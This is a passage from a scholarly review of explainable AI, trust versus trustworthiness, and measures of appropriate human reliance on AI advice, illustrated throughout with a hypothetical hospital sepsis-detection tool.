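| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item |

NIST released version 1.0 of the *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to NIST's overview page. The compliance guide *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) says the White House told NIST to revise the framework in July 2025, but NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

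NIST does not weigh the seven characteristics equally. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition and draws it as the base on which the others stand. "Accountable and transparent" runs alongside all the rest because it bears on each of them. "Explainable and interpretable" has no special position. (By "interpretable", NIST means that users can tell what an output means in context, not that the model is simple.)

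A tool can do very well on explainability and badly on nearly everything else. Suppose the sepsis scorecard counts only fever and high lactate, and sounds the alarm only when a patient has both. Everyone on the ward can follow it, and the explanation for any alarm is complete and true. But it will miss the older patients whose sepsis doesn't cause a fever, which makes it unreliable and unfair to their age group. If the vendor also keeps patients' records on an unprotected server, the tool fails on privacy and security as well.

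Being able to read the scorecard helps with some of these problems. A doctor who treats old people would spot the trouble with fever in seconds, while with an opaque model she might need months of data on missed cases. NIST notes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. Still, nobody will find the unprotected server by studying the scorecard. Much of explainability's value comes from helping people check some of the other items on the list.

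The lists also leave it unclear whether explainability is a condition of trustworthiness or just one desirable characteristic among others. NIST accepts that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when a more accurate model is harder to interpret, and that they rarely all apply in one setting. Yet it also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An opaque sepsis tool with an excellent test record could count as trustworthy if such trade-offs are allowed, but not if its weakest characteristic decides the matter. NIST leaves such choices to whoever has to make them in context, which is reasonable for a risk framework but doesn't resolve the question.

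### What the XAI 2.0 manifesto makes of the confusion

Longo and colleagues discuss this relationship in section 3.4.2 of their manifesto, which sets out 27 open problems in XAI. They think XAI could help with most of the EU group's seven requirements, although people mainly connect it with transparency and explainability. They find even that connection unclear, because the literature is full of contradictory claims. Some researchers call trustworthiness a main goal of XAI, while others call XAI a part of trustworthiness. Some say XAI changes people's belief in a system's trustworthiness, and others say it should support the "trustworthy integration" of systems. Longo and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to terminology. They argue that nobody can say how XAI and trustworthiness are related until researchers agree on what each term describes.

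Defining the terms precisely removes some of the contradictions. Trustworthiness can be the goal of XAI as a research field while the explanations it produces are part of what makes a system trustworthy, just as brake engineers aim to make cars safe and brakes are part of a safe car. The claim about belief is harder to reconcile with the others because it is about trust rather than trustworthiness. An explanation can change what a clinician believes about the sepsis tool without changing the tool.

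Longo and colleagues propose distinguishing between trustworthiness as a property of an AI system, "trustworthy AI" as an enabling technology for responsible and safe AI, and the technical requirements that a trustworthy system must meet. For a hospital with a sepsis detection tool, the property is whether the tool merits trust on a particular ward. The enabling technology is the set of methods vendors use to build and check such tools. A technical requirement might be that the tool explains every alarm. The distinction is useful because a tool could meet every written requirement and still not merit trust, for example if the requirements overlooked patients who have sepsis without a fever.

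In this scheme, XAI is one of the seven requirements, but it must also contribute to trustworthiness as a whole. Longo and colleagues want researchers to connect XAI with specific properties of trustworthy systems, from design to use, and to measure whether those properties are present and what effect they have. They cite a report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity that relates 150 properties to NIST's seven characteristics. They also consider XAI important for AI governance, the rules and oversight institutions use to manage AI's risks.

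Longo and colleagues end the section less carefully than they begin it, noting that the current debate treats XAI as vital for reducing society's uncertainty and worry about AI. But worry is an attitude, and a persuasive explanation can reduce it just as well for a bad tool as for a good one.

The manifesto also says that there is sometimes little reason to spend much effort explaining a model that is inaccurate, unlawful or unfair. This is reasonable once someone knows the model is bad, but in the husky experiment, some of the students stopped trusting the bad classifier only after seeing the explanations.

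### Engineering for trustworthiness instead of trust

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, argue that producing trust is the wrong goal for designers who use explanations. They write for software engineers, who have to turn broad aims into workable requirements. Many of the dozens of papers linking explainability with trust assume that explainability is a suitable way to get people to trust a system. Kästner and colleagues call this the explainability-trust hypothesis and argue that it does not hold in general. Some experiments they cite support it, but in one by Kizilcec and colleagues too much information eroded trust, and in another by Papenmeier and colleagues explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it.

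Newer evidence shows that explanations can raise trust a good deal, but it still doesn't support the general rule. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval experiment in which average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations had the most influence on novices, who are presumably the least able to tell whether the reasons are any good.

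Kästner and colleagues point out that an explanation might not raise trust if the person already trusts the system completely, doesn't understand the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a problem. The last of these happened in the husky experiment, so LIME would have failed there if the aim had been to make the students trust the classifier.

They therefore recommend designing for trustworthiness, which they define in two parts. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if

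- (a) it works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written specification. A hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Condition (b) makes trustworthiness partly relative to the person. Kästner and colleagues imagine a new cancer-detection system that is trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to her oncologist friend, who knows nothing about how it works. However he feels about the system, he lacks a good reason to believe that it works.

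They put trustworthiness first partly for practical reasons. Designers can do a lot to make a system work and to supply evidence that it does, but trust also depends on advertising, people's experience with other systems and what their friends think. The moral argument is that a racist system for assessing defendants will do harm in court if judges trust it, so a fair system that judges are slow to trust is still better. Finally, trust in a bad system tends to fade as people see it fail, while people can come to trust a good one over time. Trust still matters, as Kästner and colleagues agree, because a sepsis alarm that works well can't help patients if every nurse ignores it.

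Explanation is relevant to condition (b) because people are often better placed to judge whether a system works if they understand it, and accurate explanations can give them that understanding. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is an epistemological claim about what justifies the belief that a system works, so experiments showing that explanations fail to raise trust don't count against it. They leave open which explanations justify that belief, and under what conditions.

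The strength of this argument depends heavily on how trustworthiness is defined. Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy if it can keep its contract, meaning the behaviour a user expects of it. Under this definition, which is close to condition (a) alone, explaining a finished model to a user doesn't make it more trustworthy. Kästner and colleagues link explainability more closely to trustworthiness because they include the user's justification in their definition.

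Their version of (b) also has the awkward consequence that an explanation that misdescribes a tool could help it meet both conditions. They adopt an internalist notion of justification, on which whether a belief is justified depends, roughly, on the reasons available to the person. A clinician who sees a plausible but false explanation, and has no cause to doubt it, might then be justified in believing that the tool works. If the tool does work, it would meet both conditions. Kästner and colleagues speak of *accurate* explanations, but their definition doesn't require accuracy.

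### Trusting the doctor who uses the AI

A large clinical trial could also satisfy condition (b), by giving the oncologist excellent grounds for believing that the cancer system works, even if he never learned how. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that, beyond such evidence, an explanation adds very little to the doctor's justified trust in the AI, but may well give patients a reason to trust the doctor who uses it.

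They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring. To trust something, in their sense, is to rely on it with little or no checking, so trust includes behaviour as well as attitude. In the best case, the system's actual trustworthiness causes the person to form a justified belief that it is trustworthy, and the person checks less because of that belief. On this account, explainability fosters trust only if it helps to justify the belief and thereby reduces the checking.

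Ferrario and Loi describe four doctors to show that believing in a tool and checking it less don't always go together. The first has used the tool many times, knows its error patterns, has discussed its workings with the engineers and now rarely checks it. The second thinks the tool is good as long as somebody supervises it, and so keeps checking. The third likes the interface and hardly checks at all. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no view of the tool yet and checks everything. Only the first doctor, who knows the tool's error patterns, trusts it in the full sense. The third behaves the same way, but liking the interface is a bad reason to check so little.

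Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations don't make other doctors as well informed as that one. Developers can establish how reliable a model is by testing it, without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi see no justification for rating an explainable model with limited test data above an opaque one that has succeeded on many more cases of more varied kinds. Also, a doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is an error is monitoring the tool, and so is not trusting it in their sense.

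They consider the objection that a patient might reasonably trust an AI more after learning that its developers had used explanations to find and fix its faults. They reply that the repaired model still needs testing, and that the trust should rest on its test results. The newsgroup experiment partly supports their reply. People improved the classifier by crossing out words, but the evidence that it had improved was its accuracy on the web pages.

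The same experiment also shows that an explanation can be a good way to find out that test cases are unrepresentative, a point the reply leaves out. The original classifier had passed its test on held-out posts, but the explanations revealed that those posts shared the quirks of the training data, which made the result badly misleading. Test results justify trust only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet. Ferrario and Loi's requirement that the cases be varied partly addresses this, but developers don't always know in what ways the cases need to vary.

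A patient usually has to trust a doctor who uses an AI, not the AI alone. Ferrario and Loi call this pair the AI-user dyad, and argue that an explanation can make the pair more reliable without making the AI itself more reliable. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. She hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate, on average, than doctors with her experience. Then an explanation shows her that the pixels that mattered most to the AI are far from the lesion, which gives her a good reason to go with her own diagnosis.

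This explains what Ferrario and Loi describe as an apparent paradox: the public can trust AI in medicine only if it can trust doctors not to trust the AI completely. It also fits the example of the hundred patients, in which the tool stayed the same but the discriminating explanation improved the clinician's final decisions, which are what a patient should care about.

The persuasive explanation improved them a little too, by making the clinician defer to the tool more often. Ferrario and Loi describe a different mechanism, in which the doctor learns when to doubt the AI. They argue for it without testing it experimentally, and they say it works only to the extent that explanations make doctors better at detecting the AI's errors. To find out whether explanations do this, they want researchers to measure how accurate doctors' decisions are with the AI's help, as well as how much people feel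 they need to check it.

They also suggest that patients could treat explainability as a stand-in for reliability, since hospitals seldom know how well a particular doctor does with a particular tool and would be unlikely to tell patients if they did. That seems too quick, because knowing that a doctor's software gives explanations is useful to a patient only if doctors make fewer mistakes when they have explanations, and someone would have to measure that first.

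## The view that explanations should help people rely on AI only when it is right

Ferrario and Loi argued that explanations could teach doctors when to doubt an AI, but left it to others to test whether they do. Many researchers who run experiments on AI advice see teaching people when to doubt the AI as the main purpose of an explanation. In their view, an explanation succeeds if people follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Greater trust or reliance is not a success in itself. By this standard, the persuasive explanation in the example of the hundred patients fails, because it also led the clinician to follow more wrong recommendations.

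Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that earlier research mostly tried to get people to accept as much advice as possible. That made sense if the advice was always correct, or if the adviser was selling something, like a financial adviser on commission. But a hospital that buys a sepsis tool wants its clinicians to reject the tool's advice whenever it is wrong.

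### Why trust ratings are a poor guide

Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, argue that trust questionnaires can't replace such measures. A trust rating reflects someone's general impression of a system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on what they do in each case. People may rate a system highly because it usually agrees with them, even if both are wrong.

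Suppose two clinicians both rate their trust in the sepsis tool at five out of seven, and each overrules it on 12 of the hundred patients. One overrules it on the 12 patients where only she is right and makes 92 correct decisions, while the other overrules it on 12 patients where only the tool is right and makes 68. They would still get the same score on a trust questionnaire and the same count of how often they followed the tool.

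The questionnaires also measure different things. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found that definitions and scales varied widely. Some scales concern the system's competence, while others measure something closer to an emotional bond. Schemmer and colleagues' questionnaire includes the statement "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Someone could agree with that and still think the AI's latest answer was wrong.

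Ratings do carry some information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, much higher than the average in Patton's collection. But this correlation doesn't distinguish between following the AI when it is right and following it when it is wrong.

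### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Ten of the 22 experiments measure appropriate reliance roughly by counting how often people's final answers match the AI's right advice and differ from its wrong advice. These counts don't show whether the advice influenced people, because people often reach the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice. A clinician who never looked at the sepsis tool would still appear to follow 58 of its 80 right recommendations and reject 12 of its 20 wrong ones.

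Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to judge each case before and after seeing the advice. They count only cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ and one is right, and calculate two shares.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first judgement.

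Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on each. The clinician who never looks at the tool scores 0 for relative AI reliance and 1 for relative self-reliance. In the sepsis example, 22 patients count towards relative AI reliance and 12 towards relative self-reliance.

| Condition | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Switches to wrong advice |
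|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 22 (36%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 22 (82%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Discriminating explanation | 14 of 22 (64%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The last column is 100% minus relative self-reliance, included to make the comparison easier. Without an explanation, the clinician switches to right advice (36%) about as often as to wrong advice (33%). The persuasive explanation raises both rates to over 80%, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong than she was without it. Only the discriminating explanation helps her tell them apart.

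The measures also show when a clinician with the tool will do better than the tool alone, which happens if she saves more patients by overruling wrong advice than she loses by rejecting correct advice. She saves 11 and loses 8 with the discriminating explanation, but saves 2 and loses 4 with the persuasive one. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard, calling reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

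### Fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI's accuracy was normally 86%, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be right on exactly half.

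Relative AI reliance was 30% without explanations and 39% with them, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 72% and 69%, and average trust was nearly the same in both groups. People with higher trust switched to correct advice more often, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers. Raising trust would therefore probably improve relative AI reliance and worsen relative self-reliance.

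Without explanations, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time and switched to right advice only 30% of the time. They mostly stuck with their first answer and could barely tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the 72% rate of keeping right answers as a sign that people could tell when advice was wrong. With explanations, the gap between the two switching rates grew from about 1.5 percentage points to 8. This may be a real improvement, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. Accuracy with the AI's help was not significantly higher than people's accuracy alone, which was only slightly better than guessing.

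Other experiments are inconclusive. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance but lowered relative AI reliance. The same pattern would appear if people had just become more reluctant to switch to the AI's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

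### What the measures leave out

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out the patients on whom the clinician and the tool agree, including the 8 on whom both are wrong. An explanation that led the clinician to notice one of those shared errors might save a life without changing either score. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because they regard correcting a shared error as collaboration rather than reliance.

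The measures also require people to make a judgement before they see the AI's advice, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may give the advice less weight, which could explain why so few of their participants switched. On a hospital ward, an AI alarm may well sound before anyone has formed an opinion.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One does and the other defaults. By that measure, the loan officer was right to follow the AI the first time and wrong the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed their own judgment or the AI's, whichever was more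 likely to be right given what was known at the time.

The harm each kind of error does also matters. If missing a case of sepsis is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician should act on any alarm with more than about a 9% chance of being right. Most of the alarms she acts on might then be false. If she had first judged correctly that a patient did not have sepsis and then acted on a false alarm, Schemmer and colleagues' measures would count that as overreliance, even though her policy was sensible.

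Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address both problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the human's judgement and the AI's advice, knows how likely the human and the AI each are to be right, and follows whichever has the better expected result. A hospital could set the scoring to penalise a missed case of sepsis more than a false alarm.

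Guo and colleagues then split the gap between the ideal person's score *R* and the real person's score *B* into two parts:

$$R - B = (R - R_m) + (R_m - B)$$

$R_m$ is the best score anyone could get while switching to the AI's advice exactly as often as the real person does. The first bracket is *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The second is *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. If all errors count equally and the ideal person can always tell who is right, *R* is 92 in the sepsis example, and the losses, counted in patients, are as follows.

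| Condition | Right decisions | Best possible at that rate of switching | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74 | 82 | 10 | 8 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Discriminating explanation | 83 | 85 | 7 | 2 |

The persuasive explanation gains four patients only because it makes the clinician switch more often, and her discrimination loss stays at 8. The discriminating explanation reduces that loss to 2.

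This analysis also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that they relied on it too little. Yet the same researchers often find that most individual errors came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance. The clinician with the persuasive explanation is an example. She scores 78, between her own 70 and the AI's 80, but she accepts ten wrong recommendations against her own right judgement and rejects only four right ones. In Guo and colleagues' terms she relies too much, because she switches in 82% of disagreements and the ideal person would switch in 65%. But she loses more by switching on the wrong patients than by switching too often.

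Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't significantly improve people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal person would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal score with hindsight, which exaggerates what anyone could have achieved, but they reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate.

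Some experiments can't show much benefit from combining people with an AI, however good the explanations are. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment, by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal person would have gained very little by using the participants' judgement as well as the AI's.

They add in a footnote that an explanation would never change the ideal person's choice. A program computes the explanation from the case and the AI's output, and the ideal person has already made full use of both. Explanations can therefore help only because real people are not ideal. A clinician may not know how often the tool errs on patients like this one, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should tell her this rather than only describe how the tool decides. She also has limited time and attention, so an explanation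 might help by saving her work.

### Answers that are cheaper to check than to work out

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are very hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld think explanations help when a task is like this, because checking the AI's answer saves the person the work of finding one.

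A maze is their clearest example. The AI marks the maze as solvable and draws a path through it. Finding a path might take the user several minutes, but following the drawn one takes seconds. If the line never crosses a wall, the answer is certainly right. Even an AI that is less accurate than its user can help, because the user catches its mistakes and solves only those mazes herself. A line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze is unsolvable, though, because there may be another way through.

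The explanation is much less useful if the maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest one. A path to the exit the AI recommends doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. It might, but the user would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

A quotation from a source can work as well as a maze path. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. Highlighting fails when the AI has to judge whether a film review is positive. It may highlight praise for the special effects in a review that goes on to call the film terrible. The AI did use the highlighted words, but the user has to read the whole review to know whether the answer is right.

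As with the film review, highlighting part of a medical image usually doesn't show whether the AI is right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a speck outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt it, as the dermatologist does in Ferrario and Loi's example. But she still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, and the AI might have been right for the wrong reason. If it highlights a suspicious spot inside the lung, she knows where to look, but not whether the spot is cancer. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely expose errors in practice, because an AI can easily make a wrong prediction for a reason that looks sensible.

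A clinician can't confirm the sepsis tool's diagnosis by reading a list of inputs either, but she can sometimes check one of them, such as the lactate reading. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so such a partial check could be useful.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In 5 of them, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all 5 the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification. Of these, 21 showed no such gain, including one on sepsis treatment, and the other 3 showed a gain that also occurred without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were out. A fairer test would classify the explanations before the results were known.

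If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a path through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI found the answer some other way and drew the path afterwards. They limit this claim to single decisions, and accept that developers who want to debug or audit a model may need to know what it really did.

### Getting people to check

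People don't always check an AI's answer, even when they can. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tried to change this with *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice, such as by making them wait to see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People followed the AI's advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose software by asking clinicians which version they trusted most could pick the one they performed worst with.

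Cognitive forcing is based on the assumption that people accept wrong advice because they rely on quick, intuitive thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people weigh effort against benefit, though not necessarily consciously, when choosing whether to do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. Accepting takes the least effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or a right answer is valuable enough.

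This could explain why explanations had so often failed to reduce overreliance. In two earlier experiments, the explanations didn't make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. In one, reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage the question was about. In the other, people had to guess the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, which were just as hard to guess.

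Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that solved mazes. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher payments for correct answers.

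The effect of payment is mildly encouraging for high-stakes work, since clinicians presumably care more about a septic patient than participants do about a small bonus. But clinicians are often short of time, which makes checking harder. A maze is also the ideal case for this theory, because anyone can check a path with certainty. Although the studies show that people will check when it is easy, they leave open how to make a diagnosis easy to check.

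Later work on cognitive forcing, or making people think first, is fairly positive. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on features or examples had no effect. Most of this evidence comes from laypeople, the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments. Guo and colleagues found a more mixed result in an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal amount of reliance (a lower reliance loss) but were no better at choosing when to rely on the AI (a slightly higher discrimination loss).

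### Showing explanations only when trust is low

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors with low trust in the AI rejected more of its correct advice, and doctors with high trust accepted more of its wrong advice. The researchers therefore propose showing a supporting explanation only when trust is low. They expect doubtful users to read it critically, whereas users who trust the AI may accept anything that sounds plausible.

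The researchers tested the idea on doctors and on laypeople answering science questions. If a participant's latest trust rating was 4 or lower out of 10, the next recommendation came with a few sentences of supporting argument, and the participant had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. At these moments of low trust, participants rejected correct advice 13–31% less often than people who never saw explanations, and their accuracy was 10–19% higher. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and it made the doctors less accurate than showing none.

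When trust was high, Srinivasan and Thomason tried the opposite, a *counter-explanation* that gives reasons why the AI might be wrong. It might say that bronchitis is the most likely diagnosis but that one symptom could point to something else. Counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Decisions were most accurate overall when both kinds of explanation were used, each at the level of trust it was meant for. A ten-second pause before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

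These results are promising, but each group had only 20 doctors, and the AI the doctors used was simulated. The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's earlier interactions and did poorly. Their participants also learned the right answer after every case, while a clinician may wait days to find out whether a patient had sepsis, or may never find out.

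Another problem with a fixed threshold is that low trust may be deserved, in which case a well-written argument for the tool could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later versions could compare a user's trust with how reliable the AI is. They also accept that showing explanations selectively won't suit every setting. A clinician with moderate trust would get no reasons, even if she had to explain the decision to the patient's family.

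## The view that high-stakes AI should be tested or built simple, not explained afterwards

Post hoc explanations can teach a clinician when to overrule a tool only if they are good, and two groups of critics doubt that they are good enough to justify trust. One group would trust an opaque model that has passed demanding tests, much as doctors trust a drug that has done well in trials. These critics would want a hospital to run a clinical trial of its sepsis tool. The other group would replace the opaque model with one that people can read, so they would want the hospital to look for a scorecard that works as well as the tool.

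### Medicine often works without explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues from cases like aspirin and lithium that doctors routinely use effective treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. When they adjust a treatment for a patient unlike those in the trials, they may be unable to say what they based the adjustment on.

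London also thinks plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. A series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one large trial the people who took them had higher rates of lung cancer and death. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London prefers careful testing to a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for the accuracy they lose.

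*To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision software, adds that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. London's main example of this danger is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers, Caruana and colleagues, preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight on asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies *under standard care*, and that it would be a mistake to use it to answer a different question, such as who needs intensive care. He would have regulators approve each system only for the tasks it has been tested on, as they approve drugs for particular conditions.

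That rule is sound, but the example doesn't support London's view as clearly as he suggests. Test records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so the network would pass. A trial in which doctors used its scores to decide who needs intensive care could expose the problem, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone without that care. Someone who could read the model might notice the problem before the trial.

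### Reliable processes as grounds for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the testing view a philosophical basis called *computational reliabilism*. Under this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the program that calculated it is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

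Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether its results hold when the model's assumptions change, or review its record of successes and failures in use. Experts can also judge the process. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán calls this an *externalist* account, because the justification comes from outside the algorithm instead of from its inner workings.

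Durán and Jongsma object that post hoc explanation moves the problem without solving it. If a program draws a heatmap to show which parts of the input influenced a network's output, the doctor needs some reason to believe the heatmap, but the program that drew it is also too complicated for her to check. This objection works against explanations that come from a second opaque program, but it has much less force against a scorecard, which needs no second program.

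Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never get the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree, so Durán and Jongsma want people to keep making the decisions.

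Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is less clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma say reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. The more consistent reading is probably that transparency is one useful kind of evidence of reliability among several.

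Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about medicine in 2021. Atf and Lewis report that Ghassemi's group think current methods are unlikely to deliver what people expect of them in decisions about individual patients, and call explainability there "a false hope". The group ask for rigorous validation instead. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* similarly objects that people use explanations to restore confidence in models applied to unfamiliar patients, although the explanations themselves have had too little clinical validation.

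### What validation involves

Developers usually start by testing a model on records they held back from training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but can miss one that relies on quirks shared by all the records. *External validation* tests the model on data from elsewhere. Rudin, a computer scientist, describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which showed the type of machine used and nothing about the lungs. During the pandemic, University of Washington researchers found the same kind of shortcut in models for detecting COVID-19, which relied on text markers and on how patients were positioned, according to CLP Magazine, a trade publication. Testing such a model on X-rays from a hospital that labels them differently would quickly expose the problem.

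Validation also has to measure accuracy within subgroups. Suppose that 10 of the hundred patients in the sepsis example are old people without a fever, and that the tool is right on only 4 of them. It is then right on 76 of the other 90, or 84%, and the overall figure of 80% doesn't show the difference. Ten patients are far too few to establish it. Measuring accuracy to within about ten percentage points either way takes roughly a hundred patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of admissions, the hospital needs about 10,000 records.

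An accurate tool may still not help anyone, since doctors may ignore its alarm or may already have started treatment. A *prospective trial* follows new patients as they arrive and compares care with the tool to ordinary care. London wants such trials to measure results that matter clinically, which for sepsis would include deaths. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal overtreatment. A patient who recovers after needless surgery looks like one whom the surgery saved, so a single hospital's records won't show the mistake.

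The last part is *monitoring after release*. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer model that correctly learns to predict severe disease in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overstate the severity of cancer in patients from that area. They also question the comparison with aspirin, because its mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A sepsis tool is particularly hard to monitor. If an alarm leads to early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the hospital can't easily tell whether the drugs prevented sepsis or the alarm was false.

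### A good average and the patient in the bed

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine because it can undermine both a model's ability to generalise to new settings and the quality of the decisions clinicians make with it. Testing directly addresses generalisation but does much less to help a clinician decide about one patient.

If she knows only that the sepsis tool is right 80% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time, her best policy is to follow the tool for every patient. That gives 80 right decisions out of 100, but it gets wrong the 12 patients whom only she would have got right. Durán and Jongsma don't want her to follow the tool blindly, yet an average gives her no basis for choosing when to overrule it. She would need another clue, such as how confident she feels or how well the tool does on similar patients. Researchers have tried showing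 users such clues. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that current explanation methods are unsatisfactory, but that doctors should still be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

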